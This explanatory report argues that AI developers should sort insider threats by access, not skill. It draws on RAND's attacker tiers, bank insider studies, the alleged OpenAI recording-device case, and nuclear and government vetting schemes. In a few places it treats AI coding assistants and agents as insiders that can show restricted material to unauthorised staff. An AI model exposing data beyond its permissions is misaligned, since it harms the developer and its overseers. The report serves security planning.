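# Defining insider tiers at AI developers by access rather than technical skill

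## What is an insider, and where does RAND's scale of attackers place one?

An insider is a person, or now an AI system, with authorized access to an organization's premises, systems or information, who may misuse that access. Companies that develop advanced AI have a particular reason to worry about insiders because their most valuable asset is a set of files that some of their staff can reach. Security planners usually divide possible attackers into tiers, from hobbyists at the bottom to the intelligence services of large states at the top, and match a package of defenses to each tier. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American policy research organization RAND set out such a scale for AI developers, ranking attackers mainly by expertise and resources. The alternative is to rank insiders by access, meaning the systems, files and keys that each of them can reach, on the ground that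 AI can now supply expertise to nearly anyone. Insiders already have an unusual position on RAND's scale, so judging the alternative requires a fairly exact understanding of that scale.

### Insiders, weights and credentials

Official definitions differ on whether someone without current access can be an insider. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes anyone who has or once had authorized access to, or knowledge of, an organization's resources. That covers employees, contractors, vendors, custodians and repair workers with a badge, as well as people who only know the organization's pricing or strategy. The National Insider Threat Task Force, another US government body, uses a narrower definition, which appears in *Insider Threat Mitigation* and is based only on access. An engineer who left last year and remembers how the storage system works is an insider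 to CISA but not to the task force. The narrower definition is more practical for building tiers because an organization can list the permissions it has issued but not what people remember.

Both definitions cover only people. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *insider*, uses the broader word "entity" for something inside the security perimeter that is authorized to use system resources but uses them in ways nobody approved. That could be a program as well as an employee. Rex Booth, head of information security at SailPoint, argues in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that machine accounts and AI agents inside a company now count as insiders. SailPoint sells security software, and vendors gain from wide definitions. But security staff at AI companies have a similar worry. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND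 researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that these staff are increasingly concerned about internal coding assistants, which can read much of a company's code and may show restricted material to employees who don't have permission to see it.

An insider need not intend any harm. CISA distinguishes negligence (ignoring prompts to install security updates, or letting a stranger follow through a secure door), accidents (sending a sensitive document to a mistyped address) and deliberate acts such as theft, leaking or sabotage. It also includes collusion with outsiders, and threats from contractors who are not formal members of the organization. RAND accepts that a large portion of insider risk comes from people with no bad intent, but its attacker tiers cover only insiders who act deliberately. It deals with mistakes elsewhere, under headings such as exposed passwords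 and faulty configuration.

They would take the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. RAND concentrates on weights partly because they condense the computing, data and improvements in method that make a model expensive to build. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and can run the model with only the weights, the architecture (the model's structure before training, which the weights themselves may reveal) and computing power, which RAND estimated in 2024 at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. The developer's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to the copy. By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

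Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. They run to terabytes, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. Most work with a model does not require free access to the whole file, so a developer can let staff run the model through an interface that makes copying hard. Two employees who work with the same model every day may therefore differ completely in whether they could steal it.

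Access to the weights is controlled by credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a system who a person is and what they may do. Credentials blur the line between insider and outsider, because a system treats anyone who sends a valid one as the employee it belongs to. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, obtained sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung in part through spearphishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular person.

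Access also doesn't necessarily follow technical expertise, and the person with the most access at a company could be someone who has never written code. Experts told RAND that even where there are several layers of access control and encryption, some people may have "break glass" access for emergencies, administration or legal compliance, in some cases to every relevant encryption key. RAND's examples are people in technical operations, the legal department and law enforcement. RAND found this route especially worrying, partly because some of these departments are not technically adept and so are easier targets.

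### Five sizes of attacker

RAND built its scale to give companies and governments a common vocabulary. AI developers had begun to publish voluntary policies that tie a model's security to the danger it poses, but in 2024 these policies did not yet include concrete plans for achieving that security. Developers often describe the security they promise by naming the attackers a model must withstand. A regulator learns little from a promise to keep out "sophisticated criminals" unless the regulator and the developer define the term the same way.

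RAND based the scale mainly on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion): six government specialists in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and published cases, it compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine groups that range from attacks on outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it nascent but likely, or if several of them reported uses that remain secret.

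The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each tier of attacker. RAND's scores run from 1, for up to a 20 percent chance of success, to 5, for more than 80 percent, and each score in between covers 20 percentage points. The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with commonplace defenses, and they count an attack as a success if it moves the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain. RAND showed the experts its tentative scores, took corrections, and held workshops to debate them.

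The results should be treated as informed judgments. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND describes the scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not as averages. Only two of the 32 interviewees were insider specialists, which is weak support for the treatment of insiders, although RAND reports that concern about insiders was an emerging point of consensus across the whole group.

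RAND calls its tiers operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. Each describes a kind of operation, and not a kind of person.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure; no access to the organization |
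| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals; also insiders with much less expertise | Several months (the ten) | Up to $1 million (the ten) | Major attack infrastructure but no access (the ten); significant access (insiders) |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
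| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades; the same state resources |

The descriptions are rough upper limits, so an operation belongs in OC2 if it is comparable to, or less capable than, one competent professional with a few weeks and $10,000. RAND treats the categories as thresholds along a continuum and warns that the titles are only intuitive examples, which the definitions override. It estimates that the top countries can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most.

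Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, mirror the categories. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts, one at SL2 most professional opportunistic efforts, one at SL3 cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and one at SL4 most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one.

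Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND used the feasibility scores to help decide where each measure belongs. A defense against a given vector first appears at the lowest level whose matching attacker category scores above 1 for that vector. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3, so defenses against it begin at SL3 under this rule. RAND adjusted the resulting lists in further rounds with its experts, so the rule doesn't fully determine the levels.

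Both sets of definitions were still in use in 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced them and extended the framework from model weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress.

### Five factors on one scale

RAND acknowledges that attackers differ in funding, expertise, workforce size, preexisting access to the organization, and infrastructure, but it combines all five into a single scale. The scale is monotonic, meaning that each category by definition includes the capacities of every category below it, so an OC3 operation can do anything an OC2 operation can.

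Combining five factors into a single scale requires weighing them against each other, even if nobody states the weights. An attacker who leads another on every factor clearly ranks higher, but if one has more money and the other has more access, their order depends on how much money a given amount of access is worth.

This difficulty hardly arises for outside attackers. People, time, money, infrastructure and expertise increase more or less together down the table, and no attacker from the hobbyist up to the ten professionals of OC3 has any access to the organization. An attacker who is ahead on one factor is nearly always at least level on the rest, so combining the five factors into one scale loses little information. That simplification seems reasonable for outsiders. RAND defends it on the grounds that companies and policymakers need some notion of increasingly capable attackers to raise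 security in steps as models become more dangerous, and that readers can adjust the scale if their own threats don't fit.

An insider breaks the pattern, with a great deal of one factor and perhaps very little of the other four.

### The insider in OC3

RAND puts attempts by insiders in the same category as an operation by ten experienced professionals with months of time, up to $1 million, major infrastructure and no access to the organization. These insiders, for example a senior member of the research team, have "significantly less resources and expertise" but significant access to sensitive resources.

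RAND groups the gang and the insider together because robust defense against each requires a comparable level of investment, even though the necessary measures overlap only in part. SL3 therefore includes both sets of measures, among them restrictions on who can access the weights and how.

A scale that ranks threats by what it costs to stop them helps a company decide how much to spend on security. It also makes sense to group insiders with some outside attackers. A gang that takes over an employee's laptop or password gains that employee's access, so a control that limits what the employee can do also limits the gang. RAND notes that SL3 measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who can masquerade as insiders.

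But how hard an attacker is to stop differs from what the attacker can do, and RAND's scale leaves out much of what one would want to know about insiders. Its feasibility scores don't show how an ordinary employee acting alone would fare, because each score reflects whichever member of a category is most capable of the attack in question, and RAND itself observes that OC3 is especially mixed. The score for finding and exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's maker rises from 2 at OC2 to 4 at OC3, presumably because of the professionals in OC3. The score for planting a malicious device, such as a doctored USB stick, also rises from 2 to 4, but that increase might be due to either the professionals or the insiders. The score for direct physical access to sensitive systems rises from 1 to 3.

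The definition also does not distinguish between levels of insider. "Significant access" describes the senior researcher reasonably well. But CISA also counts the repair worker with a badge as an insider, and a large AI developer will have many people whose access falls between the two, such as engineers who can run a model but not copy it, administrators who can change other people's permissions, and lawyers with emergency keys. RAND has a single tier for all insiders with significant access and no tier designed for those with less.

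Including insiders in OC3 also means that an attacker in a higher tier can't always do everything an attacker in a lower tier can. A disgruntled lawyer with emergency access to encryption keys belongs in OC3 but can't do what the lone professional in OC2 can. OC3 includes OC2's capacities only as a category, because its most skilled members have them.

OC4 and OC5 must by definition include an insider's access. Judging by RAND's scores, a state could get that access by bribing an employee, which scores 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, or by training a candidate and placing that person in a sensitive job, which scores 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Insiders therefore appear in the scheme both as attackers themselves and as people used by attackers higher up the scale. A recruit may not know which role they are playing, because, as RAND points out, a recruiter can pose as anyone and fit the story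 to the target's convictions. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast, for example, might be told of a plan to slow it down. A company that looked only at that employee's own skills and resources would badly underestimate the operation.

### What SL2 leaves out

Insiders first appear in OC3, and each security level corresponds to the category of the same number, so SL2 does not have to deal with them. RAND states in a note under SL2 that the level's threat model excludes insiders, and in the same sentence calls them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level".

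SL2 keeps weights off local devices, encrypts them, logs sensitive interactions and tracks copies across the network, all of which would make theft somewhat harder for an employee. But a developer can meet SL2 in full without making any claim about its own staff. Because RAND orders by cost and insiders are expensive to stop, protection against them comes late, even though a company with SL2 defenses already has employees with access.

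Later work at RAND makes the gap look wider. In 2024, every human-intelligence vector, including bribery and extortion, scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, meaning that small-time attackers would seldom manage to turn an employee. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human-intelligence threats, along with other weaknesses in personnel and process, as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. The two sets of ratings concern different assets, which probably explains much of the difference, since a research idea, unlike a multi-terabyte file, can slip out in conversation. Still, the experts' ratings are evidence against assuming that insider threats arise only from the middle of the scale upward.

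In 2024 it was reasonable to rank one employee with significant access and modest skills alongside ten experienced professionals with no access. The employee did not know how to get past the controls, and the professionals needed months to gain the access the employee already had. RAND expected some of this to change. It describes its scores as estimates of current feasibility and notes that language models were already automating spearphishing. But its scale has no row for a single person with a senior researcher's access and the working knowledge of ten professionals on call. It is unclear how well a scale that trades access off against expertise would work once expertise is easy to obtain.

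## Does AI assistance make skill a poor way to sort insiders?

To do deliberate harm, an insider needs access to the asset, enough skill to use that access, and a motive. AI now gives much of that skill to nearly anyone who asks. If every employee can draw on roughly the same expertise, a security team can learn little from an employee's own abilities about how dangerous they would be, but a lot from their access. By this argument, developers should define insider tiers by access.

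The argument holds motive fixed and leaves it to vetting. This simplification probably understates how much access matters, because a foreign service choosing whom to recruit would look for people with access.

The premise that harm requires access, skill and motive is true almost by definition. The other two premises are empirical, and either could be false. One is that AI helps unskilled people much more than skilled ones. If it helped everyone equally, the experts would keep their lead. The other is that AI doesn't make access as easy to get as skill.

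### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 50 have some way to access the model weights. Ten of the 50 are experts in computer security and 40 are novices. Without AI, an expert who tries to steal the weights succeeds with probability 0.8 and a novice with probability 0.1. With AI, the probability rises to 0.9 for an expert and 0.7 for a novice.

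| Group | People | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Successes without AI, if all tried | Successes with AI, if all tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with a path | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8 | 9 |
| Novices with a path | 40 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4 | 28 |
| Everyone else | 950 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

An expert is eight times as likely to succeed as a novice without AI, but only about 1.3 times as likely with it. Hardly any of these people would ever try, but the proportions in the last two columns hold if all of them are equally likely to. A company that watched only its ten experts would have covered two thirds of the danger before AI and about a quarter of it afterward. The total danger also roughly triples with AI, and nearly all of the increase comes from people whom tiers based on skill would rank lowest.

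Novices can account for most of the danger even if AI leaves them much less capable than experts. In a group of 10 experts and 40 novices, where each expert has a 0.9 chance of success, the novices account for half of the expected successes once their own chance reaches 0.225. At 0.3, an expert is still three times as likely to succeed as a novice, yet the novices account for 12 of the 21 expected successes. Skill can therefore help predict whether an individual would succeed and still be a poor guide to where a company should put its defenses.

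AI assistance would make much less difference at a company where nearly everyone with a path to the weights is already a strong engineer. But skill tiers would be of little use there anyway, because they would put nearly everyone in the same tier.

The small numbers in the table's bottom row need care, because if each of the 950 people without a path had a 1 percent chance of success, they would account for 9.5 successes, slightly more than the ten experts. AI could plausibly raise that chance by helping someone trick a colleague out of a password or exploit a flaw in an internal system. The company would therefore have to check that these people really have no path by measuring their effective reach (everything a person could get to alone) as well as their recorded permissions. If AI made it easy for anyone to acquire access, access would lose some of its predictive value too.

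### How much skill AI supplies

The example depends heavily on the jump from 0.1 to 0.7. Researchers could test this directly by recruiting novices and experts, giving each of them an ordinary employee's account on a realistic company network, and asking them to get a protected file out without being noticed, half of them with AI and half without. The key result would be how much AI narrows the gap between novices and experts. Tests in which a model attacks a system by itself show what the model can do, but not how much a particular person gains from using it.

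Results from attacks that start outside the network would also need adjusting before being applied to insiders. Breaking in is often the hardest step for an outsider, but an employee skips it, so a model's ability to find unknown software flaws helps an insider less. The employee still has to locate the asset, work out which permissions lead to it, and move the data without raising an alarm. Much of this involves ordinary engineering questions, such as how a storage system is organized or how to copy a large directory, and a model trained to refuse help with hacking is unlikely to refuse an employee who asks them.

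Some evidence suggests that AI helps with this kind of work. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to the code, they said, could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository was dense and complicated, which may have deterred some would-be attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights.

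In this example, AI removes an obstacle that had accidentally protected the company. Permissions stay the same, but more of the people who hold them can make use of them. This is consistent with the argument, but the example describes only what has become possible and includes no measure of how many people could find a given secret with and without an agent.

AI very likely gives novices some advantage, since current systems write working code and explain unfamiliar software on request. How much it helps someone already inside a company is much less certain. But if skill was never much of an obstacle for insiders, the case for access tiers doesn't depend on how much AI helps them.

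### Bank insiders who needed little skill

Older research suggests that skill was often a poor way to sort insiders even before AI assistance. *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) examined 23 incidents in American banking and finance between 1996 and 2002, involving 26 insiders. The US Secret Service, which investigates computer fraud, ran the study jointly with the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. Fifteen of the incidents were fraud, four were theft of intellectual property and four were sabotage. The researchers used investigative reports, court records and interviews to trace each incident from the damage back to when the insider first had the idea.

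The US Secret Service's *Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center Release Comprehensive Report* (2004) attributes most of the cases it covers to insiders with minimal technical skills. In 87 percent of the cases, the insiders used simple, legitimate commands. Only 9 percent involved a script or program, and 13 percent involved disguising one's identity on the network or flooding a system with traffic. The researchers found no evidence that any of the insiders had scanned for weaknesses beforehand, and at least 39 percent of the insiders did not know what technical security measures their employer had in place.

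Two credit union employees took money to improve people's credit reports. Updating those reports was part of their job, so they could delete bad entries and add false good ones, and the losses exceeded $215,000. An AI assistant probably would have added little. In the terms of the worked example, the ratio between the novice's and the expert's chances of success was already close to 1 long before chatbots were available.

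If these cases are typical, access tiers were already justified in 2004, and AI strengthens the case for them. However, the study reports the share of insiders who held technical jobs (23 percent) but not the share of all bank employees who did. If, hypothetically, one in ten employees had a technical job, a technical employee would have been about 2.7 times as likely as any other employee to appear in the study. Skilled employees could therefore be more dangerous individually even though most offenders were unskilled.

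Randazzo and colleagues also warn that their cases may not be representative. They found the cases through press reports, court databases and Secret Service investigations, and companies often keep such incidents quiet. The sample excludes skilled insiders whom nobody caught, so it probably overstates the share of crude methods.

Skill also seems to have mattered more for some kinds of harm than for others. Technical employees carried out all four acts of sabotage. (The study calls them the only four insiders in technical positions, but it also puts the share of insiders in such positions at 23 percent, or six of the 26.) One of the four, angry about the size of an annual bonus, planted a "logic bomb", code set to do damage at a chosen time. It deleted 10 billion files on more than 1,300 servers, and repairs cost about $3 million. The largest loss in the study, over $600 million, came from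 a currency trader who had a college minor in computer science and had written much of the software that recorded the bank's trades. The trader kept changing that software to hide the losses.

Both people had unusual access as well as unusual skill. The saboteur could distribute code to servers across the country, and the trader could alter the system meant to check the trader's work. The bank made this worse by having one supervisor oversee both the trader and the auditors. Tiers based on access would have flagged both people as readily as tiers based on skill, and would also have flagged the credit union employees.

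The study does not support access tiers based only on administrator rights. Only 17 percent of the insiders had system administrator rights, and Randazzo and colleagues concluded that neither privileged access nor a technical position was necessary for an attack. A bank that put its administrators in the top tier and everyone else at the bottom would have placed most of these insiders in the bottom tier. The access that mattered was ordinary permission to change a valuable record. Defining access tiers therefore has to start with identifying the asset and who can reach it.

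Formal permissions were also an incomplete guide. In at least 43 percent of the 23 incidents, the insider used their own username and password. In at least 26 percent, the insider borrowed someone else's account, used an unattended terminal or talked somebody into helping. The researchers had this information for only 18 incidents, and among those the shares are 56 and 33 percent. So a sizable minority of insiders went beyond the access their employer had granted them, and they did so without AI.

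It's unclear how far evidence from banks applies to AI developers. A clerk who falsifies a record is using a system built for changing records, while someone who copies terabytes of weights may be working against a system built to prevent copying, which could require real technical work. Lack of skill has therefore probably limited insiders more at a developer with strong defenses than it did in these banks, and AI could make a large difference by removing that limit. If a developer's defenses are weak, the bank cases are a better guide and AI may add little. Either way, the developer would do better to sort its staff by what they can access.

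### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, US prosecutors brought a case against an OpenAI engineer that also involves AI assistance. It has not gone to trial, and the claims here about his conduct are allegations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on about September 30 in an executive conference room, attached to a television's rear USB port. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about September 28. The FBI arrested the engineer, who had worked at the company since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

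Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarizes the US Attorney's press release and the BBC's reading of the complaint, reports that the engineer asked a workplace productivity tool many questions between August 17 and September 16. He allegedly asked about building addresses, meeting room capacity, calendars, and where executives and outside partners usually met. According to AsiaOne, prosecutors alleged in a later court filing that he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

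The other alleged source of help was a chatbot account associated with the engineer's wife. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports the FBI's claim that he used the account, and the complaint cites identifiers it shared with his own. Between September 24 and 30, the account's user allegedly submitted prompts about building, installing, testing and disguising a recorder and connecting to it remotely. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes several of them, including requests for a recorder that would start when someone spoke, for live listening through a browser, and for a way to "encrypt the SD card". The prompts also allegedly mentioned the custom header and unique network address of the device that OpenAI later found.

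If the dates are right, the installation came about four days after the first of these prompts. That is fast, but the alleged user was an engineer at a leading AI company and might well have managed it without help. To show that AI gave him a skill he lacked, prosecutors would need evidence of what he could do before, and the charge doesn't require such evidence.

The alleged physical access is at least as informative. According to the complaint, the engineer had no authority to enter the conference room or attend meetings there. The Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that security footage showed him near the room about half a dozen times in September. The room had no camera when the device was planted. OpenAI then added one, and according to the FBI it recorded him entering and looking behind the television on October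 5. The complaint also states that he left a bag holding his wallet, his identification and another recorder in a different room.

The company's rules did not allow him into the room, but by the FBI's account he could walk in. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' view that the case shows why AI companies need tighter controls on employee access to sensitive information. That seems right for the internal search tools, if they returned information that an engineer did not need. A stricter rule about the room would have changed nothing, because he was already barred from it. The room lacked something to enforce the rule, such as a lock.

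It is less clear how OpenAI found the recorder. The Justice Department says only that OpenAI personnel found it. In *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats*, Cross (2026) credits a routine sweep by a team that looks for surveillance equipment, but also writes that the company found the device using its own AI models. No other account confirms the sweep. OpenAI itself described a narrower use of its models, to understand the device and where it had come from, which it said led to a specific employee.

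OpenAI also said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have since made wider allegations. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026) covers their claim of Saudi support, and Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports a claim that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. These claims looked weaker by late November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) describes a defense motion that says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence for the theory of trade-secret theft or the speculation that he was an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that nobody should presume their investigation is complete. On November 24 the judge allowed his release on a $1 million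 bond and, according to The Jerusalem Post, said the government did not have a "spy story".

Even if a court accepts every allegation, one case can't show how often insiders use AI or whether AI makes them more likely to succeed. This one also came to light because someone found the device, and if the recorder had been better hidden, there would have been no case. It does illustrate why access tiers would have to cover more than who can copy the weights, such as who could enter a conference room where executives discussed unreleased research or use an internal assistant that could see their calendars.

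### What AI may not supply

Skeptics can point out that an insider needs more than technical skill. Stealing from a particular company also requires knowing where things are, who checks what and which alarms work. The insider must be careful, since a single slip can expose the whole plan, and must stay hidden, which may be the hardest part. A chatbot trained on public text has no information about the company's private arrangements, and it cannot make a careless person careful. If inside knowledge, care and the ability to stay hidden still separate successful insiders from failed ones, skill in a broad sense would remain a good basis for tiers.

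Some of the evidence supports this. One bank insider told Randazzo and colleagues which dates the auditors were most likely to check, and had timed the thefts to avoid them. Help Net Security's *Insider threat in financial services sector* describes a later CERT and Secret Service study of 80 fraud cases between 2005 and 2012. On average, the insiders had been in their jobs for more than five years before they began the fraud, and their employers took nearly three years to catch them. Experience could explain both figures, although an employee may also turn to fraud after five years because of new debts or a grievance. If the OpenAI complaint is accurate, someone with plenty of technical help left a recorder in a bag with his own identification.

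But employees learn the audit calendar by working in the right place for long enough, not through technical skill, so this knowledge tends to come with access. Sorting staff by security expertise would put a veteran clerk who knows every check near the bottom, while sorting them by access would at least take into account what the clerk can reach. Length of service might also be worth recording alongside access, since employees learn the checks over time.

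Company-specific knowledge is also becoming easier to get from software. An internal assistant connected to a company's calendars can find where its executives meet, which a public chatbot can't do, and an agent with permission to read a large codebase can explain it to someone who joined last week. What an insider can learn this way depends on what the assistant can read and who may use it, and both are questions of access. If a company lets every employee search everything, new employees can look up much of what used to take years to learn.

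Insiders seem to need less care to do damage than one might expect. In the bank study, 65 percent of the insiders had not considered the possible consequences of their actions, yet they still caused harm. The sample includes only insiders who were caught, so it can't show whether careful insiders do better.

The difficulty of staying hidden depends on the crime. A fraudster who wants to be paid every month has to avoid detection every month, and the long delays in the later CERT study reflect that. Someone who steals model weights needs to get past whatever would stop the transfer only once, a much shorter task than years of concealment. Investigators might identify the thief within a day from the system logs, which helped to identify the insider in 74 percent of the bank incidents, but the copy would already be gone. AI advice could help the thief complete the transfer, and so could a permission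 that makes it look normal.

AI could make insiders either harder or easier to detect. In 85 percent of the bank incidents, someone besides the insider knew at least part of the plan, and some insiders gave themselves away by approaching a former co-worker for help or by other visible preparations. An insider who asks a chatbot instead leaves one fewer witness. But the questions may leave a record, and prosecutors in the OpenAI case rely heavily on such records. How much this protects a company depends on whether it can see the conversation. It can log the use of its own tools, but it can't see conversations on a personal account or with a model running on an employee's home computer.

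The objection is strongest for sabotage and long-running concealment, where technical people in the bank cases did damage that their colleagues probably could not have done. A developer worried about someone quietly altering a training run would have reason to watch its best engineers more closely than other people with the same permissions. This supports using skill to decide how to monitor people within an access tier. It is a much weaker reason to rank a skilled employee who can't copy the weights above an unskilled one who can.

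## How do nuclear security and government vetting sort insiders?

Nuclear plants and government agencies rank insiders by the harm their jobs would let them do, and give little weight to technical skill. The practice is decades old. US rules on sensitive government posts carry out an executive order from 1953. These schemes also consider factors that a list of permissions leaves out, such as an insider's power to give orders and how likely the insider is to attempt harm.

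### Access, authority and knowledge in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency gives states non-binding advice on protecting nuclear facilities from their own staff. Its 2020 publication *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* describes insiders by their access, authority and knowledge. Every insider has at least one of these advantages over an outsider, and one may be enough to pose a threat.

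Access means being able to reach areas, equipment, information or computer systems, in person or remotely. A technician who enters a storage vault to service a sensor has access. Authority means permission to carry out operations or direct other people. The IAEA gives the example of a headquarters manager who has little physical access to a plant but could issue a counterfeit order to deliver material elsewhere. Knowledge includes how to bypass alarms or the accounting system that tracks nuclear material. A planner who knows when a shipment will leave has useful knowledge even without going near it.

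The manager is the hardest of these people to fit into access tiers. A research director at an AI developer might have no permission to copy the weights but could tell an engineer to send them to a supposed partner. A measure of what each person can reach alone would not include this indirect access, so the developer would also need to know whose instructions its staff would follow without checking.

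Operators can limit each attribute separately. They limit access by admitting people only to the areas their work requires, and to critical areas only during their shifts. They limit authority by dividing duties and setting written rules for who may remove material from a vault, when, and with whose approval. They limit knowledge by splitting sensitive information into separately controlled pieces, taking particular care with information about weaknesses in the plant's security. An insider then has to step outside their normal duties to complete a theft, so colleagues are more likely to notice.

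Small amounts of access can also add up. States sort nuclear material into three categories by how attractive and dangerous it is, and protect the top category most heavily. The IAEA warns that an insider could collect enough lower-category material to make up a higher-category quantity, perhaps by repeatedly taking amounts too small for the plant's instruments to detect. Access tiers have the same weakness if a company rates each permission separately, since several harmless-looking permissions might together let an insider reach the weights.

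The IAEA classifies insiders separately by their willingness to act. An unwitting insider helps an attacker without knowing it, for example by clicking a malicious link. A passive insider knowingly supplies information but does nothing else. An active insider might open doors, disable alarms or steal material, and can be violent or non-violent. Passive and non-violent insiders would probably stop if they expected to be identified, so records that tie each action to a named person should deter them. Such records would do much less to deter an insider willing to use force.

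Staff records don't show whether an employee is willing to use force, so planners use these categories mainly to write threat assessments and test scenarios, such as whether the defenses would hold if a non-violent insider switched off an alarm for attackers outside. Access and authority are easier to record for each job, which makes them a better basis for permanent tiers.

### Government posts and the damage they allow

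The US government classifies posts by how much damage their holders could do. Under federal regulations (the eCFR's *Designation of National Security Positions*), agencies assign each national security post one of three sensitivity levels. The holder of a noncritical-sensitive post could cause significant or serious damage to national security, the holder of a critical-sensitive post "exceptionally grave" damage, and the holder of a special-sensitive post "inestimable" damage. Other posts are rated low, moderate or high risk. The *PV Basics Fact Sheet* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal personnel vetting, defines these ratings by potential harm, including harm to the public's trust.

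The hiring manager describes the job's duties in an online tool, and the human resources office validates the resulting designation, according to the Department of Commerce's *Position Sensitivity*. The designation determines how thoroughly investigators look into whoever takes the job. Agencies are moving from five tiers of investigation to three. The Interior Business Center's *Three Tier Investigative Model* matches the three tiers to jobs as follows.

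| New tier | Designation of the post | Classified access it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk, non-sensitive | None |
| Moderate | Moderate-risk public trust; noncritical-sensitive | Secret, Confidential, or the Energy Department's L clearance |
| High | High-risk public trust; critical-sensitive; special-sensitive | Top Secret, compartmented intelligence, or the Energy Department's Q clearance |

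The change is still under way. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) says that in April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to offer investigations under the new standards, and that all investigating agencies should offer them by the end of September 2027.

A post can be sensitive even if its holder never sees a classified document. The critical-sensitive level includes people who run critical infrastructure and could "act independently without detection" to compromise it. It also includes people with unlimited access to and control over unclassified information, including proprietary information, whose disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage. The regulation doesn't apply to private companies, but in a government laboratory, an administrator who could copy a frontier model's weights alone and undetected would be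 a plausible candidate for this level. The ability to act independently is close to what an access-based tier needs to measure, which is a person's effective reach rather than their job title.

Three tiers alone would be too coarse to determine who can see what. A clearance only makes someone eligible for classified information up to a certain level. Executive Order 13526, which governs such information, also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning the person needs the particular information for official work. Two analysts with Top Secret clearances may therefore be unable to read each other's files. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives separate counts of eligible people at the Department of War with and without access.

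An AI developer could easily blur this distinction by treating a strict background check as a reason to grant access. The check shows that the company found no reason to distrust an engineer, not that the engineer's current project requires the weights. That requirement may change next month while the result of the check stays the same.

### Continuing checks on the most sensitive jobs

The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has additional rules for people who work with them. The eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* covers jobs involving nuclear explosives or the highest category of nuclear material. It also covers people who know about weaknesses in the protection of shipments, so knowledge alone can put a job in the program.

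The program defines access partly as being close enough to a weapon or material to steal, damage or tamper with it "in spite of any controls", so access doesn't depend on written permission alone. The department tries to reduce what a job allows before it examines the person who does it. Managers who want to nominate another type of job for the program must first ask whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make that unnecessary and, if so, adopt them where practicable.

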